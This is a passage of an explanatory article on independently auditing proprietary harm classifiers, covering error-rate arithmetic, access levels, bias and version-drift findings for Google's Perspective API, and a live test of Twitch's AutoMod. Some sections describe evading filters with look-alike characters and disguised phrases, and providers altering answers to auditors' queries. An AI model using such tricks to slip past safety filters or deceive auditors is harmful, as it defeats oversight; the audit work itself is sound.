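# Public access to proprietary risk classifiers and the obstacles to testing them independently

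## What a risk classifier does and what it takes to test one

A risk classifier is a computer model that scores how likely a piece of content is to be harmful. Companies train these models on examples that people have labelled, then run them over posts, images, private messages and conversations with chatbots. The targets include hate speech, threats, signs that a user may harm themselves, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) report in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, that the largest platforms act on billions of events a day. No human staff could read that much, so a model's score often determines which items a person sees.

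Most of these classifiers are proprietary. The owner keeps the model secret, usually along with its training data and settings, so outsiders who want to know how often it errs must rely on what the owner shares or what they can observe themselves. Even with the owner's full cooperation, measuring these errors takes a surprisingly large amount of labelled data because harmful content is rare.

### From content to score to flag

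A classifier outputs one or more numbers. A program that sends text or an image to OpenAI's moderation model gets back a score for each category of harm, a yes-or-no flag for each category and one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The program reaches the model through an API, an interface that passes inputs to a company's model and returns the outputs. The system flags whatever scores above a cutoff, called the threshold.

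The whole chain is unusually visible on the social network Bluesky, which publishes both its stream of posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) traces how an image is labelled. Bluesky sends the image to Hive, a company that sells image classifiers, and Hive's model returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual concepts. A separate program, Automod, then turns the scores into labels by fixed rules. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces the label "self-harm". For sexual content, Automod checks for pornography before milder categories. It ignores the scores for many other concepts. By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled as pornography and puts a warning in front of those labelled as self-harm.

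Someone chose Hive's threshold of 0.96, and the same model could be used with a different one. A higher threshold would produce fewer wrong flags and more misses, and a lower one would do the reverse. Keller (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation*, says that classifiers' performance depends heavily on such trade-offs, which platforms make during both design and deployment. Many companies use two thresholds and send anything that scores in the "unsure" band between them to human reviewers. Winder and colleagues point out that a company could widen this band during testing and claim a "100% moderation rate", although it would never have enough reviewers to work that way in practice. Some companies now use large language models as classifiers, and these may return a verdict without a score, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

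The consequences of a flag vary. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or acting against the account. Platforms also demote posts in users' feeds (Wisniak, 2025, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*). In other settings, a flag can lead to a call to a parent or a report to the police. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports that specialised prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Their accounts had been hijacked and used to post abuse material. The detection software had identified the material correctly, so a test that only compared flags with images would count all these cases as successes.

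### Four rates and a worked example

Every item that passes through a classifier ends up in one of four groups. Harmful content is a true positive (TP) if the system flags it and a false negative (FN), or miss, if the system lets it through. Harmless content is a false positive (FP) if the system flags it and a true negative (TN) if not. From these counts come the rates that any test tries to establish:

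- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall, the share of all harmful items that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN)
- False-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN)
- Prevalence, the share of all content that is really harmful: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

If a company scans 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are abusive, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% will correctly flag about 90 images and wrongly flag about 1,000.

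| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 / 1,090, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve flags point at a harmless image. The model has not malfunctioned; there are simply ten thousand times as many harmless images as abusive ones, and a tiny fraction of a huge number swamps a large fraction of a small one. The general relation is

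precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

When the same classifier scans a collection in which one image in ten is abusive, its precision rises to 99%. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence in the test data. The companies that Winder and colleagues interviewed tended to aim for about 95% on measures that balance precision and recall, but such a score can fall sharply when the model moves from a test set rich in harmful examples to ordinary traffic.

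Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. In the example it is 99.9%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99.99%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) demonstrated the problem on real data in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They ran a crude ten-keyword filter over 1.7 million news-site comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, although it caught only a third of the toxic comments.

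In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) report that native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022, and that on average 0.29% were hateful. The researchers then tested existing classifiers on this sample and found no threshold, in any language, that gave both high precision and high recall. The scores were still useful for ranking, since about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Flagging everything in that 3.2% would catch, very roughly, one hateful tweet for every twenty-odd flags, which is tolerable if people review the flagged tweets but far too imprecise for automatic deletion.

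### Why misses are so hard to count

Precision is easier to check than recall if the tester can see what the system flagged. The tester has people judge a random sample of the flagged items and counts how many were flagged correctly. Checking recall requires searching through everything the system did not flag.

In the example, 10 missed images lie among some 999,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged images would contain 0.1 missed images on average, so about nine times in ten the tester would find none. Finding none would also prove very little, because even if the classifier had missed 50 of the 100 abusive images instead of 10, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about three times in five.

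Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96,000 labelled items. Lower rates require more. At 1 in 100,000, the rate of misses in the example, the same formula gives a number larger than the total the company scanned, so in practice testers would have to label nearly all the images. More efficient sampling can reduce the labelling, but someone still has to supply the unflagged content. Outsiders can often see what stayed up on a public forum but not what came down, and they can see neither for private messages.

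Bluesky is an exception. Its openness allowed Singh and colleagues to audit its labels, but the evidence is still thin. They judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Precision across everything Bluesky labels is probably higher, because they sampled evenly from nine categories, while about two-thirds of all the labels they collected were for pornography, where they agreed with every label. To estimate recall, they read 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, or 22%. With only 27 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. For the kinds of harm that Bluesky detects automatically, the estimate was 60%, based on ten posts.

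Such counts also depend on who decides what is harmful. In the same audit, the researchers agreed with only about half of the labels for rudeness. Nearly all of those posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversation, while Bluesky's moderators may have seen the whole thread. Some of the apparent labeling errors may therefore be mistakes by the researchers.

### What a tester may be given

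An audit here means a systematic test of a classifier by someone other than the team that built it. Auditors can use several kinds of material, each suited to different questions.

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, such as a model card (a short public statement of what a model is for and where it fails) | What the company tested and what results it reports | Whether those results hold for live content |
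| Query access: sending inputs and seeing outputs | How often the model errs on the tester's own examples, and for which groups or dialects | Precision on live content; the cause of an error |
| Samples of flagged and unflagged content | Precision and, with enough labelling, recall in actual use; which users the errors hit | The cause of an error |
| Training data and labelling instructions | Why the model errs: missing groups, skewed labels, an odd definition of harm | How often it errs |
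| Weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets | Which features drive a score; which inputs would defeat the model | Whether the company really runs these weights |
| Threshold and rules used in deployment | Whether a miss comes from the model or from the settings around it | How good the scores are |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call query access "black-box" access. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's inner workings, and white-box access is full access to the model, including its weights. They use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to documents, data, code and deployment details. External researchers often have only query access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access beyond queries at the leading AI companies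 as "highly limited".

Casper and colleagues think query access is too little. Nobody can try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones testers guess will matter. A tester who thinks only of English insults, for example, will learn nothing about how the classifier handles Turkish ones. Queries also return only the output of the whole system, so testers can't examine a filter separately or see why an error occurred. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of queries, which provide concrete evidence about a system regardless of its inner workings and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit.

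For risk classifiers, the two positions are compatible. With a good set of harmful and harmless examples, a tester can query the model to measure its recall and false-positive rate on that set, and to check whether it treats two dialects differently. The tester cannot measure precision in use this way, because it depends on how common harm is on the platform. Query limits can also make a test impractical. By the formula above, measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 harmless inputs. When Singh and colleagues did their work, Hive allowed ordinary developers 100 requests a day, so the test would have taken more than two and a half years.

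The Bluesky audit also shows how knowing the threshold and rules helps a tester explain missed labels. Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 harmful posts that Bluesky had missed. In 22 cases, Hive's model had given a raised score that fell short of Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it had given high scores for concepts that Automod had no rule for. Someone who saw only the missing labels might well have blamed the image model for all 36, but retraining it would have been the wrong fix for at least those 14.

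Testers also need to establish that the system they are testing is the one in use. When Singh and colleagues ran 336 labelled posts through Hive's public API and Bluesky's published rules, they reproduced 92.6% of the labels. They suspect that Hive serves different versions to developers and large customers, and they could not confirm that Bluesky still used the rules it had published in 2024. Models also change over time, and the companies in the Ofcom study retrained theirs at intervals ranging from an hour to a year. A provider that recognises an auditor's queries can also alter its answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that altering two answers out of 400 can hide a one-point excess in the gap between two groups. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying audit results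 at the moment of use among the field's unsolved problems.

### Who wants to know, and why companies refuse

Researchers mostly want rates they can compare across platforms and languages, and enough detail for others to repeat the measurement. A user whose post was removed, or whose name was passed to the police, wants to know what triggered that decision, whether a person reviewed it, and how often flags of that kind are wrong. Both types of error matter to groups targeted by hate speech, because a filter may miss abuse aimed at them and also remove what they write about it. A good average over all users can hide either failure. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) looks for both in five commercial services.

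Companies that decline to open their classifiers give four main reasons. People who know how a filter works can evade it. The model and its data are trade secrets. The test content belongs to users who are entitled to privacy. And CSAM test data are illegal to hold, so some vendors in the Ofcom study develop their models "blind" by sending the training job to an authorised body, such as the local police, and receiving only anonymised results.

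## Google's Perspective API: a secret model that anyone could query

Perspective API is a free service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds tools against online harassment and censorship, launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. A program sends in a comment and receives a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that readers would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw has kept the model secret, but anyone could try it in a public demo. Researchers and publishers could also apply for larger-scale use, although Jigsaw never made clear how it chose among applicants. Outsiders have therefore tested Perspective more thoroughly than its commercial rivals, which makes it a good case for judging how much query access helps independent testing.

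### How it became the standard measure of toxicity

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 treated Perspective as one classifier among others and checked it against labelled data, and 18 were critiques. The other 140 relied on Perspective for their findings, so any fault in it could affect their results. In this group, 61 papers used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure how people talk to each other online, and 29 to filter the text on which language models train.

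Perspective owed much of this success to factors other than accuracy. It launched in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, when publishers and researchers both wanted a tool that could process comments in bulk. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and came to cover 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Google's name made it credible before anyone had validated it. By 2021, it was handling 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Some sites used it to warn people before they posted. Jigsaw reported that in a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after such a warning. Once benchmarks for comparing language models had adopted Perspective, researchers who wanted results comparable with earlier ones had to use it too.

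It was less clear what the score measured. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The people who labelled the training data followed a looser rule, under which a rude comment could count as toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave. It is also doubtful that toxicity generally drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

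Researchers have used Perspective's toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. It was a poor measure of incivility in tweets from the US Congress, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.33 at any threshold the researchers chose. The toxicity score was also easy to misread. Jigsaw had scaled it on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of comments with that score on a real site would be toxic.

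### What testers learned by querying it

Complaints of bias began within months of the launch. Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reported critics' warnings that the tool could promote the racism and sexism that Google wanted to reduce. Testing for bias required no special access. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German that differed in how the supposed author described himself or herself. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%. A sentence whose author called himself a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

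Open access also helped people who wanted to get around the filter. When the testers replaced the "d" in "stupid" with a character that looks the same, the score of an insulting sentence fell from 93% to 24%. Anyone could try such tricks until one worked, and companies cite this danger when they refuse access. But people were misspelling words to get past filters long before Perspective existed. Hiding the scores would have slowed them down but not stopped them, because they could still see which of their comments got through.

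For *Lost in Moderation*, a much larger audit in 2024, Hartmann and another group of colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud division between March and August. They started with four public collections of labelled English text. They ran between 7,800 and 50,000 samples from each collection through the services, then compared error rates overall and for eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and disabled people. Because the services divide harm into different categories, the auditors picked those closest to each collection's definition and used the highest score among them.

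The table shows the results for three of the services. Each cell gives the share of hateful texts that the service missed, then the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

| Collection | Perspective | Amazon Comprehend | Google Natural Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (indirect hate, largely machine-written) | 75.4% / 1.2% | 51.9% / 7.2% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (indirect hate, real posts) | 55.0% / 21.8% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 22.4% / 50.3% |
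| Civil Comments (longer, explicit comments) | 20.9% / 3.3% | 8.1% / 7.5% | 1.8% / 58.4% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 20.6% / 42.3% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 4.0% / 76.8% |

Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, most of which demean a group without using slurs. Part of the problem was the threshold for counting a sentence as hateful. Perspective ranked the sentences fairly well, scoring a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, but most of the hateful ones still scored below the threshold. On HateXplain the corresponding figure was only 70%, so moving the threshold would have helped less. Google's cloud service instead flagged too many harmless sentences. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

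The auditors balanced the collections so that roughly half the texts were hateful, a far higher share than on most sites. At Perspective's error rates on Civil Comments, its precision would be about 96% in such a collection but about 19% on a site where 1% of comments were toxic.

The audit did provide a check on Jigsaw's own figures. Perspective's model cards report scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on the ranking measure described above, where 1 is perfect. The auditors got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a collection Jigsaw had published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three collections. They needed outside test data to find that the model cards were accurate for text like Jigsaw's own but a poor guide to performance on other text.

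A service may make more errors on sentences about one group because those test sentences are harder to judge, so uneven error rates do not prove bias. The auditors therefore took almost 35,000 sentences and replaced a word for a minority with one for the corresponding majority, such as a word for Latinx people with "white", leaving the rest unchanged. Words for minorities usually produced the higher score. The difference averaged 0.24 for "gay", enough to push many harmless sentences over a typical threshold. Words for Latinx people often lowered the score, which may mean that the training data contained too little abuse aimed at them. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

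To find out which words contributed to the errors, the auditors masked words in various combinations and recorded how the score changed. This method, called SHAP, measures each word's average effect on the score. It needs many queries for each sentence, so the analysis took two weeks of continuous requests at Perspective's limit of one query a second. Words such as "queer" and "black" helped push harmless sentences over Perspective's threshold, while "lucky" and "protect" helped keep hateful ones under it.

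Two of the auditors then read about 2,000 of the errors from all five services. Neutral sentences that named a group made up about 6% of Perspective's wrong flags, compared with 27% of Microsoft's, so Jigsaw's efforts to fix this fault may have had some effect. Harmless uses of slurs made up 23%. In another 13%, the auditors thought the text was hateful and the label was wrong.

### Errors that outsiders could not trace

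Masking shows which words change a score, but explaining why the model reacts to them requires the training data. Jigsaw had that data and checked it after users reported that harmless comments about identity were scoring as toxic. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the team found that most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. People often use these words in abuse, and the model had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Dixon, Li and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, demonstrated how such an imbalance produces bias, and Jigsaw added harmless sentences containing the same words to the training set. AlgorithmWatch had suspected much the same cause but could only guess, and Google did not answer its detailed questions.

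Nobody outside Jigsaw has been able to explain Perspective's bias against dialect in the same way. University of Washington researchers found in 2019 that Perspective was more likely to rate tweets as offensive if they were in "Black-aligned English" than in "white-aligned English", according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. The people who labelled the training data may have misread the dialect, or their instructions may have told them to mark words that are rude in one dialect and ordinary in another. Alternatively, the comments they received in that dialect may have been unusually hostile.

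One could test each explanation in turn by comparing the labels of annotators who speak the dialect with those of annotators who don't, having people relabel the same comments under new instructions, and counting the toxic and harmless comments in the dialect. These tests require records that Jigsaw did not release for the model in use. Jigsaw's *Research* gives some reason to suspect the annotators, since it lists a finding that raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity. The remedy depends on the cause, since recruiting different annotators would do little good if the fault lay in the choice of comments.

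*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to score 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries. The median score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To check whether German speakers were simply ruder, the team machine-translated German tweets about Covid vaccines into English, and the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Softer language in translation probably doesn't explain such a large drop, because Italian tweets on the same subject scored about the same before and after translation. On average, a site that relied on Perspective would have removed four times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations.

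A few values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than a tenth of the German scores, whereas scores in other languages were spread smoothly. Nogara and colleagues first suspected the umlauts, but Swedish tweets, which also contain "ä" and "ö", showed no such pattern, and German tweets without umlauts did. They then trained two simple models to predict from a tweet's words whether it would receive one of the repeated scores, and neither did better than chance. A fault in the training data or the model seemed likely, but they had no way to look for it.

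### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded insults change. But users could not choose an older version or tell which one they were using. Jigsaw announced changes on a mailing list but warned its members that it could not announce every update.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured how Perspective's scores had changed over time. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with toxic text. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% drop, though their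 counts give 46%.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for the beginning of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 in the original data to 0.01. Some openings full of obvious profanity, which had previously scored as non-toxic, now scored as toxic. But the changes make it misleading to compare old scores with new ones. If a researcher scores a new language model in 2023 and compares the result with one that another team published in 2020, the new model may look less toxic only because Perspective now tends to give lower scores.

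This problem had already affected HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that listed 37 language models with the toxicity scores each had received when it was added. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text that the models had written. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic text fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small change moved it 12 places because many models had nearly the same score. The ranking stayed broadly the same, and the least toxic models hardly moved.

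Other shifts were larger. The paper on UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had reported 33.2% on a measure of the worst text a model produces. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that could explain the difference. They could discover the change only because other researchers had saved and shared their models' output. Similarly, a website that uses a fixed threshold may start removing different comments after an update, even though nobody there has changed a setting.

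### One model as filter and judge

Companies also used Perspective to develop language models. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to reduce harmful training data and to evaluate their models' output.

Using Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model can hide the classifier's mistakes. Suppose Perspective scores harmless text in African-American English too high. A developer who discards everything above a threshold will lose much of this text from the training data, and the resulting model will be worse at understanding and writing the dialect. Because the model seldom writes in the dialect, its output avoids the inflated scores, and Perspective rates it as safer than a model that writes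 the dialect well. This result gives the developer no reason to suspect the filter. Detecting the error requires an evaluation that doesn't share it, such as a review by people who know the dialect.

Vasserman told Tech Brew that "it's easy to overdo" the filtering, because people harass certain groups so often that removing toxic text can also remove much of what anyone has written about those groups. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar loop in academic work. Researchers used examples labelled by Perspective to build methods for making models less toxic, then used Perspective to test whether the methods worked. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this loop is mostly qualitative, and they did not measure how much of the apparent progress it explains. Publishing the classifier would have given outsiders a better chance of finding its errors, but it would not have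 broken the loop, because an open model used for both labelling and testing would hide its errors in the same way.

### What Jigsaw disclosed

Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw helped people find them. It published model cards, advice on thresholds and papers on how the model worked. When its own tests showed that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, it published the failure and later ran a public competition to reduce such bias. It released about two million labelled comments from the Civil Comments platform and another 160,000 from Wikipedia. In a slide presentation, Jigsaw credited its public demo with helping it find and fix problems. *Lost in Moderation* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed much less about their services. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism is not evidence that Perspective was worse than tools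 nobody can inspect.

*Lost in Moderation* treats Perspective as a counterexample to the fear that disclosure must give away trade secrets or help people evade a filter. The example is limited evidence because Jigsaw offered the service for free and so had less to lose than a company that sells one. Even then, Jigsaw withheld the material that would have explained the errors. It released far fewer comments than the 38 million records it used to train the multilingual model. Two researchers also reported in 2023 that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention.

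### The closure and the archive

News of the closure spread in early January 2026. On 8 January, qixils (2026) posted Jigsaw's e-mail to its users in *Add Perspective API*, a GitHub thread. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced, that there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool and that it will not help users move to another. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February, so large-scale testing ended for researchers who did not already have access about ten months before the service closes.

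To preserve some of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between May and August 2026 and published the scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Jigsaw gives no version numbers, so they recorded the time of each query. Researchers can use the archive to compare another classifier with Perspective on the same text, but they cannot use it to score new sentences or run new swap or masking tests.

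The team also asked Jigsaw to release the model for each language, the instructions to annotators and its remaining records of scores, or to hand the project to a group that could maintain it. There is a precedent for such a handover in Dynabench, a platform for testing language models that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Jigsaw does not appear to have replied publicly.

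### What could replace it

Some users plan to switch to general-purpose language models, including a few people who run online forums and posted in the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. Others will want a dedicated classifier. The main options differ in who controls them and in whether a tester can repeat an old result.

| Classifier | Who can run the model | Who defines harm | Can a tester repeat an old result? |
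|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw | Jigsaw | No, once Jigsaw has retrained or closed it |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI | OpenAI | Only while OpenAI keeps the same version running |
| Detoxify | Anyone | Its makers, following Jigsaw's labels | Yes, with the same weights |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Anyone | Whoever writes the policy | Yes, with the same weights, policy and settings |

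OpenAI's service, a free tool with thirteen fixed categories of harm, is the closest equivalent. Hartmann and colleagues object that developers call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change without developers noticing. OpenAI does document a version dated 26 September 2024, which testers can cite, but they still depend on the company to keep it available. The last queries in the *Lost in Moderation* audit date from August 2024, so OpenAI's relatively good results belong to an earlier model.

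Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the author meant. It covers only seven languages.

Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models with public weights that judge text against a user's written policy on what counts as harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, another open-weight model, works in much the same way. A forum for cancer patients and a game for children can thus apply different rules with the same model. But a test result applies only to a particular combination of model and policy, and changing a sentence in the policy may change the error rates. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track versions of these policies no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

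Public weights would have solved several problems that testers had with Perspective. Researchers could have kept a copy of each version and rerun old tests on it. They could have run the masking experiment as fast as their own computers allowed, instead of at one query a second. Nogara and colleagues could have traced German tweets through the model to see where different texts ended up with the same score. Testers could also have used text too private to send to a company. But public weights would also have helped people trying to evade the classifier, who could have tested ways to disguise their text on their own machines without anyone noticing.

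Publishing the weights would probably not settle the question about dialect. Weights do not show who labelled the training examples or what instructions the labellers followed, and a company can publish weights while withholding that information. A platform that downloads Llama Guard can also train it further on its own data and run it under a policy that nobody outside has seen, so a tester has to probe the platform itself to find out how often that system errs.

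## Twitch's AutoMod: testing a live filter without the company's help

Anyone could send text to Perspective and get a score. Most platforms offer no such access to their filters, so a researcher studying what they block has to open an account, post something and see whether it appears. This puts hateful text on a live service, usually breaks the service's rules and gives the company a reason to close the account. The advantage over querying an API is that the researcher tests the filter users actually encounter, with the settings they have.

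Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a text chat beside the video. Its AutoMod filter screens messages before they appear and holds suspicious ones until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Twitch (2022) said AutoMod covered 17 languages. More than 80% of channels use it, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reported the first outside test of the filter.

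### A private channel and three bots

The team needed a platform where they could post thousands of hateful messages without anyone else seeing them, and where the filter used machine learning rather than just a list of banned words. They surveyed the 43 largest platforms that host users' content and found two candidates, Twitch and Reddit. They chose Twitch because Reddit relies on plug-ins for this kind of moderation. A Twitch stream without tags is effectively private, so the researchers could run the test on their own channels. On a platform without private spaces, the same experiment would expose real users to the test messages.

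Each run used three automated accounts. The first posted messages in the chat. The second watched as an ordinary viewer and recorded the messages that appeared, which had passed the filter. The third subscribed to the notices that Twitch sends when AutoMod holds a message. Each notice showed that a message had been blocked and gave the offending phrase and a category such as misogyny.

Some messages did neither. When the researchers sent a few of these by hand, they found that Twitch was dropping them before they reached AutoMod. Most contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspected a site-wide blocklist and counted these messages as blocked too. The results therefore describe Twitch's text filtering as a whole, and AutoMod alone would have caught less.

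The test messages came from four public collections of labelled English text, which together held about 107,000 items. Two of them, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, were also used in the audit of five commercial APIs. The team sent many items more than once to compare settings, posting about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. At 0.43 messages a second, one set of bots would need about eight days of continuous posting to send that many.

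Streamers can set AutoMod to one of five levels, from no filtering to maximum, separately for different kinds of content. Except when comparing settings, Shukla and colleagues used the maximum for the four discrimination filters: disability; misogyny; sexuality and gender; and race, ethnicity and religion.

### What got through and what did not

Even at the maximum setting, 78% of the hateful messages got through.

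| Collection | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (real posts) | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written by people to fool classifiers) | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (indirect hate, machine-written) | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (indirect hate from Twitter) | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod blocked 41% of the hateful messages in DynaHate, its highest rate on any collection tested, but it also blocked 41% of the harmless ones, so it did no better there than a filter that blocked messages at random. Swearing explains much of the wrongful blocking, since nearly three-quarters of the harmless messages it blocked contained profanity.

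The figures for the Social Bias Inference Corpus probably understate AutoMod's performance. The team counted a post as hateful if every annotator had found it offensive and as harmless otherwise, so some of the "harmless" posts that AutoMod blocked had offended some annotators. A post can also offend everyone without attacking a group, and a streamer who had also turned on the profanity and hostility filters might have caught more of these. Neither point does much to explain AutoMod's results on ToxiGen or the Implicit Hate Corpus, where the hate is mostly free of swearing and AutoMod missed nearly all of it.

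To check whether AutoMod was reacting mainly to slurs, the researchers took 110 offensive messages it had missed and confirmed that none contained a slur. They then replaced the name of the group in each message with a slur for that group, and AutoMod blocked all 110. The replacements barely changed the messages' meaning, so the slurs alone must have triggered the blocks.

The opposite test used harmless sentences containing sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow some words that might otherwise break its rules if the speaker clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. The team picked 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write educational, empowering or neutral sentences around them. One read "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the middle setting and 98.5% at the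 maximum. These results show that a harmless context rarely stops AutoMod from blocking a message that contains one of these phrases. They don't show how often it blocks educational messages on Twitch in general, because the researchers chose the phrases for their sensitivity.

A moderator can also release a message that AutoMod has blocked, but in a fast chat the conversation may have moved on by then, and a streamer without active moderators may never look at the queue.

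Raising AutoMod's filtering level hardly improved its detection of indirect hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it caught 5.3% of hateful messages at the lowest active setting and 6.4% at the highest. Unlike Perspective, AutoMod doesn't provide scores, so nobody outside Twitch can tell whether its model scores indirect hate higher than harmless chat but the threshold is too high to catch it, or whether the model doesn't distinguish between the two at all.

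The team also tested evasion by disguising 50 sensitive phrases in ways that people could still read. AutoMod had caught all 50 in their ordinary form, but it caught between 0% and 42% of the disguised versions, depending on the disguise. It still recognised most disguised versions of the best-known racial slur. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that publishing this could help people get past the filter, but point out that the tricks are already well documented.

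For comparison, the researchers gave Twitch's guidelines to seven open-weight language models and asked them to judge 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24%. Their published scores imply that they also wrongly flagged more of the harmless messages, between about a fifth and more than a third, compared with about a sixth for AutoMod. Twitch also has to screen chat almost instantly, and the comparison did not measure speed or cost.

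### What the team could not find out

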